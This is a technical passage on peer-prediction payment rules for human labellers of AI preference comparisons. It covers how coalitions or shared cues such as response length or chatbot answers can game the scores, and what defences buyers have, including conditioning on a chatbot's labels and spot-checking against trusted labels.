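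In their example, customers rate a plumber. Customers think there is an 80% chance that he is good. A good plumber satisfies 90% of customers, and a bad one satisfies 15%. One scheme compares each customer's report with one other customer's and pays $1.54 if both are positive, $2.62 if both are negative and nothing if they differ. Honest customers earn about $1.40 on average, but each customer earns $2.62 if everyone always reports "negative".

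The solution is to collect four reports and pay nothing when they all match. A customer earns money when exactly two of the other three agree with her, $6.29 if she reported "positive" and $12.37 if she reported "negative". A customer who disagrees with all three others receives a small sum. Honest customers still do well, averaging about $1.82, because even a good plumber disappoints one customer in ten, so their reports don't always match.

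A cheaper version pays labellers for unanimous reports, but slightly less than they earn on average for honest ones. It costs about $1.30 per honest report, and the plans to report unanimously are still equilibria, though less attractive ones.

Jurca and Faltings proved that four is the smallest number of reports that allows honesty to be the only equilibrium in which everyone follows the same plan. A buyer who collects three labels per comparison would need a fourth. The buyer would also need to know the prior for each comparison, which is harder to know for two new responses than for a plumber.

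Other forms of collusion are harder to deter, and for some of them no payments will work:

| Who colludes, and how | What the buyer can achieve |
|---|---|
| Everyone, with one plan for all, agreed before seeing the item | Honesty as the only equilibrium in which all follow the same plan |
| Everyone, with different plans for different people, agreed before seeing the item | Other equilibria always remain, but with four reports each can leave somebody worse off than honesty would |
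| Everyone, agreed after seeing the item | No payments make honesty strictly better than lying |
| Everyone, with members paying one another | No payments work |
| Some people, with one plan for all | Simulations always found payments that work, but there is no proof |
| Some people, with different plans | Honesty can be each member's best choice if no more than half the pool colludes, though not for every prior |
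| One person with several accounts | Honesty can be her best choice even if only one report comes from somebody else, at a high cost |

If Ana knows what the others will report, she can look up which answer pays more. That answer is the same whether she prefers A or B, so her own reading can't affect her choice.

Side payments cause a different problem because a coalition of all the labellers can choose whichever set of reports earns the most in total and split the money, compensating any member who would otherwise leave. The buyer then cannot make honesty attractive to one member at the expense of another.

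These results cover only fixed plans, such as always reporting "positive". Jurca and Faltings left out plans that involve chance because they thought people would find them too complicated to use. Kong and colleagues include such plans, working with Miller and colleagues' rule and two possible answers.

### How many labellers a coalition needs

Most coalitions will include only part of the pool. In *Strong Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Bounded Group Size* (2025), Han, Tao and colleagues worked out how large a coalition must be to profit under Miller and colleagues' rule. In their version, the buyer scores each labeller against every other labeller and pays her the average score. They call honesty a $k$-strong equilibrium if no group of up to $k$ labellers can change their reports so that at least one member gains and none loses.

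The example has 100 labellers, and two thirds of honest judgements favour the first response. A labeller who prefers the first response thinks there is an 80% chance that a peer agrees, while one who prefers the second thinks there is a 60% chance. Under a version of the quadratic rule, honest labellers average 0.627. If coalition members always answer "first", each averages 0.92 when scored against another member and 0.52 when scored against an honest labeller.

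Compared with honesty, she gains 0.293 on each fellow member and loses 0.107 on each honest peer. Always answering "first" therefore pays if fellow members make up more than

$$\frac{0.107}{0.107 + 0.293} = 26.7\%$$

of her peers. Out of 99 peers that means at least 27, so the coalition needs 28 people. (Han and colleagues' text gives 27 as the smallest number, but under their own formula a group of 27 still earns slightly less than honest labellers.) In a coalition of 40, each member averages 0.68. They also prove that no other plan would let a smaller group gain, even if its members did different things.

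The calculation assumes that members care only about their average pay. A member of the coalition of 40 who reads a comparison and prefers the second response expects 0.48 under the plan, less than the 0.52 she would expect if the whole pool were honest. If people join only when they expect at least as much under the plan as they would if everyone were honest, whichever response they prefer, the coalition needs 45 members.

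Han and colleagues suggest that a buyer should choose the scoring rule that makes this number as large as possible. In their example, switching to the logarithmic rule raises it from 28 to 29. The prior can matter far more than the choice of rule. Under the logarithmic rule, with the figures from Miller and colleagues' example, a labeller who always answers "first" loses 0.024 against an honest peer and gains 0.292 against a fellow member. Nine labellers out of 100 are then enough to gain by colluding, even without counting the effort they save by not reading.

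Payments designed against collusion can withstand larger coalitions. Jurca and Faltings generated 5,000 random problems with 5 to 25 reports each and calculated the payments that would make honesty each colluder's best choice, whatever the other colluders reported. Deterring collusion added almost nothing to the cost when less than a third of the pool colluded, but the cost rose exponentially beyond that. No payments can make honesty the best choice when more than half the pool colludes, because the coalition has enough reports to offset the honest ones. With 25 reports, Jurca and Faltings could protect against coalitions of up to 12 in 96% of the problems.

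One person with several accounts is more expensive to deter, because she cares only about her total pay and can sacrifice one account's pay to raise another's. In the plumber example with six reports, if the buyer wants honesty to be worth at least $1 more than lying, the largest single payment has to be about $46 when she controls three of the accounts and $5,569 when she controls five.

The buyer must also decide in advance how many accounts to guard against, and payments designed for a large coalition aren't guaranteed to stop a smaller one. A smaller coalition knows less about what the honest reports will be, so lying may look more profitable to its members. Jurca and Faltings still expect the payments to work in practice, because the members would know that the same lie would look unprofitable if they knew more about those reports.

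All these thresholds assume that members agree on their plan before they see the item. Han and colleagues note that if members can share their opinions of the item after seeing it, honesty may fail even against a small group of fixed size, however large the pool. They suggest preventing this by assigning tasks at random or by giving people only a short time to answer, such as 30 seconds for labelling an image. A buyer can easily assign comparisons at random, but reading two long responses takes more than 30 seconds, which leaves time to message a colleague.

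## Why shared directional signals defeat the scores

Random assignment and short time limits make it harder for labellers to confer, but they can sometimes coordinate without doing so. Two strangers can both notice which response is longer or ask the same chatbot. Members of a coalition can follow a standing instruction, such as to pick whichever response recommends a certain product. Each of these is a shared directional signal, a cue that several labellers can use to favour the same answer on an item, regardless of the quality of the responses.

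### A push that the rest of the pool doesn't expect

In the BTS example, most careful readers prefer B in comparisons of the 30% kind. In an honest pool, B scores +0.285 and A scores −0.433 on these comparisons. Suppose a coalition making up a fraction $c$ of the pool has secretly agreed to answer A. Outsiders don't know this, so those who prefer A still forecast that 58% of the pool will choose it, and those who prefer B still forecast 42%. If coalition members also base their forecasts on their own reading, the predicted shares stay at 46.3% for A and 52.6% for B, while A's actual share rises to $0.3 + 0.7c$.

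A outscores B once the coalition reaches 24% of the pool, when A has about 47% of the answers. A would still lose a majority vote at that point, and needs a coalition of 29% to win one. If the coalition makes up 40% of the pool, A has 58% of the answers and scores $\ln(0.58/0.463) = +0.226$, while the honest labellers who chose B score −0.226. A buyer would see much the same pattern if many readers had noticed a bug that the pool expected most people to miss. BTS rewards the coalition for the same reason it rewards that kind of insight.

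The exact figures depend on what the members forecast:

| What coalition members forecast for A | Coalition needed for A to outscore B | A's score with a 40% coalition | B's score with a 40% coalition |
|---|---|---|---|
| What their own reading suggests (58% or 42%) | 24% | +0.226 | −0.226 |
| 58%, as if they all preferred A | 29% | +0.136 | −0.136 |
| The share they really expect, given the plan | 32% | +0.072 | −0.022 |
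| 10%, to make A look more surprising | 14% | +0.839 | −0.440 |

The low forecast in the last row lowers each member's prediction score by about 0.70, before the buyer applies the weight $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the members still gain substantially overall. B's loss in the third row is small partly because members and outsiders make very different forecasts. Mytsyk and colleagues note that such disagreement raises surprise scores.

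Choosing the label by the surprisingly popular rule wouldn't help either, and a majority vote would have been safer for the buyer. When everyone forecasts from their own reading, the average forecast for A is 46.8%, so the rule also switches to A once the coalition reaches 24%.

Always answering A also benefits the coalition on the other kind of comparison, where 70% of careful readers prefer A anyway. A coalition of 40% of the labellers raises A's share of the answers to 82% and A's score to +0.443. On the surprise score alone, 12 labellers in a pool of 100 can do better by always answering A than they would in an honest pool.

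All of this depends on the coalition's size staying secret. Suppose the coalition makes up 40% of the pool. If everyone forecasts as if it made up 10%, A's score falls from 0.226 to 0.114. If they forecast as if it made up 20%, A and B score almost the same, at +0.015 and −0.003. If everyone knows the true size, A scores −0.158 and B scores +0.285. B's score is then the same as it would be with no coalition, because the push now lowers B's actual and predicted shares in the same proportion.

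A coalition that always chose the same side would be fairly easy to anticipate, but one that slants its answers only on a narrow topic would be much harder, especially since outsiders can't learn to expect it unless they find out how earlier comparisons turned out. An outsider who finds out early also has a reason to join in, because answering A pays her more than answering B until the other forecasts catch up.

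### A cue that everyone reads

A pool can do even better than honesty without hiding anything. Suppose each comparison has a cue unrelated to quality, such as which response sounds friendlier. The cue points to A half the time, each labeller reads it correctly 90% of the time, and everyone answers accordingly. A labeller who thinks that A is friendlier forecasts that $0.9 \times 90\% + 0.1 \times 10\% = 82\%$ of the pool will choose it. With the same measure of uncertainty as before, the average surprise score is

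$$H(0.82) - H(0.9) = 0.471 - 0.325 = 0.146$$

That is about twice the 0.069 that honest labellers earn, and the quality of the responses doesn't appear anywhere in the calculation.

The labellers have replaced their judgements with a different signal, one that they can all read more reliably. Kong and Schoenebeck proved that nobody can raise the average by altering an honest judgement, but their proof doesn't cover replacing it with another signal. Everyone's forecasts are accurate and no one gains by being the only person to stop, so following the cue is an equilibrium, just as honesty is.

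The scores respond differently as the cue becomes easier to read:

| What labellers base their answers on | Average surprise score under BTS | Average cross-item score |
|---|---|---|
| Honest judgement | 0.069 | 0.08 |
| A cue they read correctly 80% of the time | 0.126 | 0.18 |
| A cue they read correctly 90% of the time | 0.146 | 0.32 |
| A cue they read correctly 99% of the time | 0.041 | 0.48 |
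| A cue they never misread | 0 | 0.50 |

Under a cross-item score, colluding labellers always earn more when their shared cue is clearer. If they never misread it, they agree every time on the same comparison but only half the time across different ones, so they earn $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$, six times as much as honest labellers. Shuffling the responses doesn't help the buyer, because the cue is part of the response and moves with it.

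Under BTS, labellers who follow a cue that nobody misreads earn nothing as long as their forecasts are accurate, just as if they always answered A. Agreeing to answer against the cue one time in ten doesn't help, because everyone would then correctly forecast a 90–10 split. BTS pays most when people read the cue correctly about 88% of the time. This is a problem for a buyer worried about labellers using chatbots, because the same chatbot can give different answers to the same question. Labellers who each ask it separately could easily end up in the range where BTS pays most.

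Raising the pay rate makes this worse. If $\alpha = 0.5$ and reading each comparison takes ten cents' worth of effort, the buyer pays about $2.90 a point so that honest labellers roughly break even. At that rate, labellers who follow the 90% cue earn 21 cents per comparison without doing the reading. Doubling the rate would give them another 21 cents but honest labellers only another ten.

A single labeller gains nothing by following a useless cue in an otherwise honest pool, but she can gain if even a small share of her peers follow it too. Suppose a fraction $f$ of her peers follow a cue that nobody misreads, and the buyer uses a cross-item score. She averages $0.5f$ by following the cue and $0.08(1-f)$ by reading honestly, so following the cue scores higher once $f$ exceeds 14%. Labellers who dislike reading would switch sooner, and each one who switches makes the cue more attractive to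 the rest.

### A ranking that has nothing to do with quality

The comparison rule from *Carrot and Stick* scores three labellers who compare three responses in pairs. If their labels fit a ranking, one of them receives 2 and the other two receive nothing, for an average of 2/3. If the labels form a cycle, everyone receives −2. When $c$ is now the chance of a cycle, the average payment is therefore

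$$\tfrac{2}{3}(1-c) - 2c = \tfrac{2}{3} - \tfrac{8}{3}c$$

Labels chosen by coin flip form a cycle a quarter of the time and earn zero. In the earlier example with Bradley-Terry scores of 1, 0.5 and 0, honest labels form a cycle 21% of the time and earn 0.11.

Now suppose that all three labellers choose the longer response. Lengths never form a cycle, so the labellers' payment averages 2/3, about six times the honest payment and the most that any pool can average under this rule. Labellers who knew the true ranking and never made a mistake would earn the same. Any other order works just as well, including the alphabetical order of each response's first word. If each label has a 10% chance of being wrong about which response is longer, cycles occur 9% of the time and the payment still averages 0.43.

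Chen and colleagues show that, for a labeller with honest peers, maximising the payment is the same as maximising the chance that the labels fit a ranking. They conclude that manipulation can only make a consistent ranking less likely. This holds if, as they assume, a labeller's strategy depends only on her own judgement and on randomness independent of what others do. But a labeller who picks the longer response isn't using that judgement, and her choice isn't independent of her peers' choices, because they see the same text.

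### Why a better formula can't solve this

The guarantees for most of the rules depend on similar assumptions. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, identified the important one, which is that each person has only one piece of private information about each item. They were mainly interested in students grading one another's essays. A student can read an essay properly, but she and all the other graders can also glance at its length, formatting and spelling mistakes.

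In Gao and colleagues' model, each person can get two signals. The high-quality signal is what the buyer wants and takes effort to obtain. The low-quality signal takes no effort, and in the simplest version it is identical for everyone and unrelated to quality. Gao and colleagues call a payment rule universal if it works for three or more people, calculates pay only from those people's reports, and doesn't require the buyer to know how the signals are distributed. Cross-item scores, Correlated Agreement and Witkowski and Parkes's three-person version of BTS are all universal.

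They prove that no universal rule can guarantee that honesty is the best-paid equilibrium for everyone. The proof takes only a few lines:

1. Take any two kinds of signal that people would report truthfully under the rule, and call the better-paid one F and the other G.
2. Imagine a task in which careful reading produces G and a useless cue produces F.
3. Everyone reporting the cue is an equilibrium, and it pays at least as well as everyone reporting what they found by reading.

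The rule can't correct for this because it sees only the reports, and the reports don't indicate where they came from.

The result is stronger when reading takes effort. For every universal rule, there are tasks in which all labellers would be better off reporting the useless cue than being honest. F and G can even have the same distribution. In the 0.7/0.3 example, this would happen with a cue that each labeller identifies correctly 70% of the time. Reports based on it would look exactly like honest ones, with the same shares and rate of agreement, so any universal rule must pay the same for both. Labellers who followed the cue would therefore earn as much as honest ones without the effort of reading.

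By the theorem, such tasks exist for every rule, but a particular buyer's task may not be one of them. Honest reporting can still earn the most if careful readers agree strongly and every available cue is hard to read or takes some effort. Gao and colleagues describe this as a matter of luck, and a buyer who has only the reports can't check whether her task meets these conditions.

Their definition excludes Miller and colleagues' rule, which requires the prior, and Prelec's original BTS, which they treat as needing an unlimited number of people. The excluded rules are not much safer. Under BTS, following the 90% cue scores higher than honesty even in an enormous pool. A buyer who knows the prior might notice that labellers agree more often than honest readers should, but not if the cue happens to produce the same rate of agreement as honest reading.

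Removing the obvious cues wouldn't be enough either. Gao and colleagues note that people can create a cue from any description they all see, for example by hashing it, which means using a fixed formula to turn the text into a number. Two labellers who agree to choose the response with the larger number would match every time, and the side they chose would vary as if at random. Few labellers would do this by hand, but a short script could. The buyer's best hope is to compare at least some reports with something known to depend on quality, such as gold items.

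### Cues that labellers share without conspiring

Honest labellers can share a cue without realising it, and the scores then reward their common bias. In an invented example, careful readers choose the better response 80% of the time when it is also the longer one and 60% of the time when it is shorter. Quality and length are unrelated, so they are right 70% of the time overall. Suppose that Ana corrects for length and is right 70% of the time in both cases. Under a cross-item score with the responses shuffled, here is what one labeller earns when everyone else reads with the bias:

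| What the labeller does | How often she picks the better response | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Reads with the same bias as her peers | 70% | 0.10 |
| Reads and corrects for length | 70% | 0.08 |
| Always picks the longer response, without reading | 50% | 0.10 |

Ana's correction reduces her pay by a fifth, although her labels are just as accurate. A labeller who picks the longer response without reading either one earns as much as a labeller who reads both with the usual bias. No rate of pay per point would therefore make reading with that bias worthwhile, even though the labellers have not agreed to collude.

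Longer responses win 60% of comparisons in this example, which may be a stronger bias than real labellers have. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that the chosen responses in human preference data were longer on average, by a consistent but modest amount. Chosen responses also expressed slightly more joy and love, and rejected ones slightly more anger. No single feature predicted the choices well, and whether a response refused the request made little difference. These findings offer a buyer some reassurance, but they describe choices people made when they had no particular reason to rely on length, and a payment rule might give them one.

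*Cheems* (2025), a guide to building Chinese reward models, reports that human labellers tended to favour the longer response when the difference in length was moderate, and the shorter one when the difference became too large. This suggests that the bias isn't simply a preference for more text. The chatbot GPT-4o also leaned toward moderately longer responses, so a labeller who reads the responses and one who asks a chatbot may be following the same cue. GPT-4o generally preferred whichever response came second, while the human labellers showed no significant preference for either position. Shuffling the order separately for each labeller should stop GPT-4o's position bias from becoming another shared cue.

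Detail can be useful, so preferring longer responses isn't necessarily a mistake, but *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) gives some evidence that this preference can mislead labellers. The researchers used a statistical method to find the labels in Anthropic-HH, a public set of human preferences, that looked most likely to reflect a length bias. Four people, including two of the paper's authors, then rejudged the pairs without seeing the original labels. Among the 100 most suspect pairs, the originally chosen response often contained factual errors, and the rejected one was relatively more accurate. The sample is small and was selected for labels likely to be bad, so it can't be used to estimate how common they are.

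Using expert labellers doesn't remove the problem, partly because careful judgements of quality can be noisier than quick judgements of length. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked practising lawyers to compare legal documents that a language model had written at three deliberately different levels of quality. Over 1,530 comparisons, the lawyers' choices matched the intended order about 67% of the time. Almost anyone would make fewer mistakes judging which of two documents is longer. Yang and colleagues also warn that strong agreement among raters may only mean that they have settled on the same surface features, which a rule based on agreement can't detect.

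A chatbot's choice may be the most profitable cue for labellers to follow. In *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) studied 10,461 comparisons between language-model responses, each labelled by two ordinary workers and two experts. They measured how much one set of labels reveals about another, using the quantity that Correlated Agreement pays for. GPT-4's labels revealed more about the human labels than one expert's labels did about another's. Taken at face value, this result means that an expert with honest peers would have earned more by submitting GPT-4's choices than her own. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer chatbots may predict human choices even better.

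This is in one respect more serious than the earlier examples, because a chatbot that predicts honest people's answers well is profitable for the first person who tries it, whereas a useless cue becomes profitable only after other labellers adopt it. However, the relationship reversed when Zhang and colleagues accounted for a separate set of GPT-4 answers, which suggests that the experts still shared something the chatbot missed.

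They also simulated mixed pools by replacing some of the workers with cheats. Up to a fifth submitted GPT-4's answers, and others clicked at random or nearly always gave the most common label. On the preference data, a randomly chosen original worker outscored a randomly chosen cheat 70% of the time on average under Correlated Agreement, compared with 50% by chance. In the worst tenth of the simulations, the figure was 43% or less, so the cheats tended to outscore the workers. The method became less reliable as more of the cheats used GPT-4. These figures are approximate because nobody knows how many of the original workers were cheating.

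Careless ratings can also lean in one direction. Ghafouri and colleagues found that it was normal for labellers to give conflicting scores to similar prompts. In one dataset, the typical labeller did so on 56% of the similar pairs they had rated. One person rated the same exchange of greetings three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100.

A buyer who assumes that careless labellers' errors are random, and so mostly cancel out, could be wrong. In a second dataset, on how harmful prompts were, the less consistent half of the labellers gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half. Part of this gap could come from the scale, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to contradict herself. The evidence is also limited because the labellers rated prompts rather than choosing between two responses.

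*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that labellers under sustained stress may come to prefer responses that offer immediate sympathy and unconditional reassurance. This would be another source of shared bias, though nobody has yet measured it. The preferences of people who work for the same contractor, on the same schedule and with the same distressing material, might shift in the same direction. The evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation, and the paper doesn't claim that strain has affected any particular AI model.

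In an example with invented figures, if stress affected a fifth of the labels and made the sympathetic response 15 percentage points more likely to win in those labels, its overall share would rise by 3 points. Starting from an even split, that would add 0.12 to a reward model's gap between the two responses. Collecting more labels under the same conditions wouldn't remove the shift.

Correlation between labellers causes a separate problem by reducing the amount of independent information in the pool. For clusters of $n$ people, they divide the number of labellers by

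$$1 + (n-1)\rho$$

where $\rho$ measures how similar the answers within a cluster are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With clusters of 200 and $\rho = 0.1$, a workforce of 1,000 provides about as much information as 48 independent people. No one has measured $\rho$ among preference labellers, and it would be useful to know. BTS assumes that judgements are independent once the true split is fixed, so a buyer with 1,000 labellers might have a much smaller pool than she thinks.

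A cross-item score wouldn't remove labellers' shared preference for sympathetic responses either. Once the order of the responses in each comparison is shuffled, that preference would look like agreement about individual comparisons, and the score would reward it.

### When labellers know more than the form lets them say

Labellers can drift together even if they read carefully and ignore every cue, because a choice between two buttons records very little of what they think. A labeller might press the same button whether she finds one response slightly better or enormously better. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (Frongillo, Kash and Monroe, 2025) studies what happens when judgements lie on a continuous scale but the form offers only two answers. Each labeller gives one answer if her judgement is above some threshold and the other if it is below.

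The simplest threshold is zero, which means choosing whichever response seems better. But a buyer might tell labellers to choose the longer response only if it is clearly better, to counter a bias toward length. In Frongillo and colleagues' main example, a labeller's judgement is the sum of two random numbers from the standard bell curve, one shared by everybody and one private. If we apply that example to the buyer's instruction, the judgement is how much better the longer response seems, and the buyer announces a threshold of 0.5.

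If the buyer pays for simple agreement, a labeller whose judgement is just above 0.5 should choose the longer response but earns more by choosing the shorter one. Some of what impressed her was probably her own private reaction, so the chance that a peer's judgement is also above 0.5 is only 42%. When labellers like her change their answers, the threshold rises, and those just above the new threshold face the same choice. Frongillo and colleagues show that the threshold keeps rising until everyone gives the same answer. A threshold of zero is also an equilibrium, but it is unstable, so any small error starts the drift.

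Dasgupta and Ghosh's cross-item score prevents this collapse but pushes labellers toward the longer response. Only 36% of all judgements are above 0.5, so a labeller near the threshold, who has a 42% chance of a match, now does better to choose the longer response, as does anyone whose judgement is above about 0.13. As labellers adjust, the threshold falls toward zero, where it is stable. Labellers still read the responses and report useful information, but they ignore the instruction, so the buyer gets the preference for longer responses that the guidelines were meant to counter.

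Frongillo and colleagues find similar limits for the three-person version of BTS and for another rule based on many comparisons. In many cases only one informative threshold can remain, and it depends on how judgements are distributed, not on what the buyer announces. This may do no harm in ordinary comparisons of two shuffled responses, since the remaining threshold is probably the one the buyer wanted. It matters more for questions such as whether a response is harmful or whether one is "much better" than the other, where the buyer has to decide where to set the threshold.

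The suggested repair is to ask labellers for more detail than the buyer needs. Labellers choose among three or more levels, and the buyer scores their choices with Correlated Agreement, then converts each choice into one of two answers. In the bell-curve example, this makes more thresholds stable, which gives the buyer some choice about where to set the threshold between the two answers.

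## Adding outside information to block shared signals

A buyer who suspects that labellers are copying a chatbot can ask the chatbot to label the same comparisons. The buyer then has the shared signal and can pay labellers only for agreement that it doesn't explain.

### Comparing labels where the cue is the same

Zhang and colleagues turned this idea into a rule called conditioned Correlated Agreement, which they presented at the NeurIPS conference in *Evaluating LLM-contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025). The buyer scores Ana in these steps:

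1. Ask a chatbot to label the comparisons, then sort them into groups by its answer. With two possible answers, one group contains the comparisons where the chatbot chose A and the other those where it chose B.
2. Take a comparison that Ana labelled and pick at random someone else who labelled it, say Ben. Ana gets 1 if their labels match.
3. Pick at random another of Ben's comparisons from the same group. Subtract 1 if Ana's label on the first comparison matches Ben's label on this one.
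4. Repeat this for all of Ana's comparisons, average the results within each group, and weight each average by the group's share of all comparisons.

If the form has more than two answers, the buyer first works out which answers count as matching, separately for each group.

The conditioned score differs from the ordinary cross-item score mainly in step 3, which requires the second comparison to come from the same group as the first. Suppose everyone copies a chatbot that always gives the same answer to a given comparison, chooses A on half of the comparisons, and gives answers unrelated to quality. Under the ordinary score, the labellers earn 0.5, as they would with any perfectly shared cue. Under the conditioned score, they earn $1 - 1 = 0$, because the chatbot gave the same answer on both comparisons and so their labels always match across different comparisons as well. Honest labellers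 in the 0.7/0.3 example still earn 0.08, because these groups are unrelated to quality.

Real chatbots' choices depend partly on quality, which reduces what honest labellers earn. Suppose the chatbot picks the answer that most careful readers prefer on 80% of comparisons. Honest labellers then match 53% of the time across different comparisons in the same group, up from 50%, and their average score falls to 0.05. To cover ten cents of reading effort, the buyer has to pay about $1.95 a point instead of $1.25. If the chatbot always picked the answer most careful readers prefer, honest labellers would earn nothing, because their agreement would add no information to the chatbot's choice.

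Zhang and colleagues intend the rule for questions where human judgment is the standard. They warn that if chatbots are much better than the labellers, any remaining agreement between people may consist of shared mistakes, which the rule would reward. This is a bigger worry when labellers compare code than when they compare poems.

Chatbots also vary their answers, so the buyer may get a different answer from the labellers. Suppose the chatbot has a usual answer to each comparison, unrelated to quality, and gives it 90% of the time. Labellers who each ask it once earn 0.32 under the ordinary score. If the buyer also asks once and conditions on the answer, the labellers still earn 0.115, more than honest labellers get. If the buyer instead asks three times and groups the comparisons by the majority answer, the copying labellers earn only 0.035.

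### Simple cheating and cleverer cheating

The rule's guarantees depend on how labellers cheat. In what Zhang and colleagues call naive cheating, a labeller either reports her honest judgement on a comparison or gives an answer that doesn't depend on it, such as by clicking at random or copying the chatbot. A more sophisticated cheat reads the responses and then blends her judgement with the chatbot's choice.

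To state the conditions, they measure how far two sets of labels agree beyond chance within the buyer's groups:

$$I(X_i; X_j \mid Z) = \sum_{z} P(z) \sum_{a,b} \big| P(a,b \mid z) - P(a \mid z)\,P(b \mid z) \big|$$

Here $X_i$ and $X_j$ are two people's honest judgements, $Z$ is the buyer's copy of the cue, and $P(z)$ is the share of comparisons in group $z$. The difference inside the bars is the one Correlated Agreement uses, calculated within each group. The average score is half the measure, although Zhang and colleagues omit the factor of one half. In the 0.7/0.3 example, the measure is 0.16 and the score is 0.08.

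If $Z_i$ and $Z_j$ are the answers that two labellers get from their own chatbots, honesty earns more than any simple cheating when

$$I(X_i; X_j \mid Z) > \max\big(I(Z_i; Z_j \mid Z),\; I(Z_i; X_j \mid Z)\big)$$

Two honest labellers must exceed chance agreement by more than two copyists do, and by more than a copyist and an honest labeller do. This condition fails in the example with the variable chatbot when the buyer asks only once.

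Protection against every kind of cheating requires two stronger conditions. Within each group, a labeller's chatbot answer must add almost no information about the right answer. Within each group and for a given right answer, two labellers' chatbot answers must also be almost unrelated. Honesty then earns at least as much as any other strategy, to within a small error that grows the further the conditions are from holding.

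Zhang and colleagues also construct a case where the second condition fails and blending pays. With one choice of figures, honest labellers match 90% of the time on the same comparison and score 0.28. If each of them instead answers A only when both her own judgement and her chatbot favour A, they match every time and score 0.32. (In this case a labeller's judgement is related to her chatbot's answer even when the right answer is known, which their model otherwise rules out. It therefore doesn't quite prove that the condition is necessary.)

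### What happened with real labels and real chatbots

The researchers tested these conditions on the preference comparisons described in the previous section, where labellers used a five-point scale, and on 3,459 social media comments. Five workers had judged whether each comment was hateful, offensive or toxic. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three small models from Google (Gemma), Microsoft (Phi) and Mistral then labelled every item three times. Two of each model's answers represented two copyists, and the third was the buyer's copy.

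The stronger conditions generally failed, even when the buyer and the copyists used the same model. One answer only roughly indicates what a model tends to choose, so two more answers from that model still agree in ways the first doesn't account for.

The weaker condition held more often. Zhang and colleagues compared two people with two copyists in 100 combinations of models and labelling tasks, with the buyer always using the same model as one of the copyists. The people agreed more in 99 of them. The exception was GPT-4 on the preference data, where two copyists scored 0.256 on the measure above and two people scored 0.225. Even after conditioning on GPT-4, a buyer of preference labels would therefore pay a pool of labellers who all used GPT-4 slightly more than an honest pool.

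The margins for the other models were also small on the preference data. When everyone used the same model, a pool that switched from copying to careful reading would have gained about 0.02 of a point per comparison. If reading takes ten cents' worth of effort, the buyer would have to pay between $4 and $5.50 a point to make the switch worthwhile.

The rule performs much better when most of the pool is honest. Zhang and colleagues ran it on the simulated mixed pools described in the previous section, with the copyists using each of the five models in turn, and compared it with four alternatives:

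- plain agreement
- ordinary Correlated Agreement
- agreement that counts only when both labels differ from the chatbot's
- the Dawid–Skene method, which estimates the right answers and each person's error rates together, going back and forth until both settle

The table shows how often a randomly chosen original worker outscored a randomly chosen cheat on the preference data. The figures in brackets are the 10th percentile across simulations.

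| Model the copyists used | Ordinary Correlated Agreement | Dawid–Skene | Conditioned Correlated Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 70% (43%) | 68% (41%) | 85% (77%) |
| GPT-3.5 | 86% (69%) | 96% (91%) | 91% (83%) |
| Mistral | 89% (75%) | 94% (87%) | 93% (88%) |
| Gemma | 87% (73%) | 92% (85%) | 92% (86%) |
| Phi | 82% (63%) | 97% (94%) | 93% (88%) |

For every model except GPT-4, Dawid–Skene does at least as well, and it doesn't require the buyer to query a chatbot. The weaker models probably disagree with people often enough to look like bad labellers, but GPT-4 doesn't. In this respect, today's chatbots are more likely to resemble GPT-4 than a small model from 2024.

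Conditioning is useful because it rarely fails badly. Across all 20 combinations of model and labelling task, its figure for the worst tenth never dropped below 71%. Each alternative dropped below the 50% expected by chance at least once.

With 15% of the pool copying a model, the rule usually needed that model's answers on only half of the items to do better than ordinary Correlated Agreement, and sometimes on only a fifth.

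A buyer who doesn't know which chatbot the labellers use can calculate a separate score for each candidate and keep the lowest. An honest labeller should do reasonably well on all of them, while a copyist should do badly on at least one. This worked in a simulation where copyists chose at random between two chatbots and the buyer had answers from both. If every copyist uses a different chatbot, the problem is smaller, because their answers agree less and older methods can detect them.

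The simulations favoured the buyer in one way, because the buyer and the copyists gave the model the same instructions. For the preference data, these included a request to ignore length and position. A labeller in a hurry is unlikely to include that request, so her chatbot's answers may depend more on length than those from the buyer's copy, and the rule would pay for the difference.

The method also can't distinguish a labeller who submits the chatbot's choice from one who asks the chatbot to check a fact and then agrees with it. Zhang and colleagues leave that distinction to future work.

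### When the buyer doesn't have the cue

If the members of a coalition choose their answers with a secret hashing formula, their choices are independent of the chatbot's. Within each of the buyer's groups, the formula therefore favours A in half of the comparisons and B in the other half. The members still earn 0.5 from one another, the same as if the buyer hadn't conditioned on anything.

The buyer can guess at other cues, such as length, tone or the mention of a particular product, but conditioning on several at once leaves few comparisons in each group. Five cues with two values each make 32 groups, so a labeller with 150 comparisons would average fewer than five per group. The buyer can avoid this by computing a separate score for each cue and keeping the lowest, but each extra cue gives an honest labeller another chance of a low score through bad luck.

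A buyer who guesses what labellers are trying to promote can counter them very effectively. If they always choose the response that recommends a certain product, the buyer can group the comparisons by which response mentions it, and their agreement no longer earns them anything. But the buyer has to think of the product first because, as Gao and colleagues proved, the buyer can't tell from the reports alone whether labellers are agreeing about quality or about something else.

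### Checking some labels and paying a flat rate for the rest

Alternatively, the buyer can check some answers against trusted labels. Gao and colleagues assume that the buyer can pay for a trusted label on any comparison from someone who reads carefully and has no reason to lie. These labels may contain errors but must be unbiased. The buyer checks each of a labeller's answers with probability $p$, and can pay for unchecked answers either by a peer-prediction score or at a flat rate that doesn't depend on the answer.

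With the flat rate, a labeller decides whether to read by comparing the effort with what she gains if the buyer checks. The smallest share of checks that makes honesty her best choice is

$$p = \frac{c}{y_h - y_\ell}$$

where $c$ is the cost of reading, $y_h$ is what she can expect from a check after honest work, and $y_\ell$ is what she can expect from a check if she follows the most useful cheap signal.

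In the 0.7/0.3 example, suppose the trusted reader always finds the answer that most careful readers prefer. The buyer scores a checked label with the cross-item score, using the trusted reader as the peer. An honest labeller matches the trusted reader 70% of the time on the same comparison and 50% across different ones, so she averages 0.20. A labeller who follows a useless cue averages zero. At $5 a point, honest work earns $1 per checked label, so checking 10% of her labels covers ten cents of effort per label.

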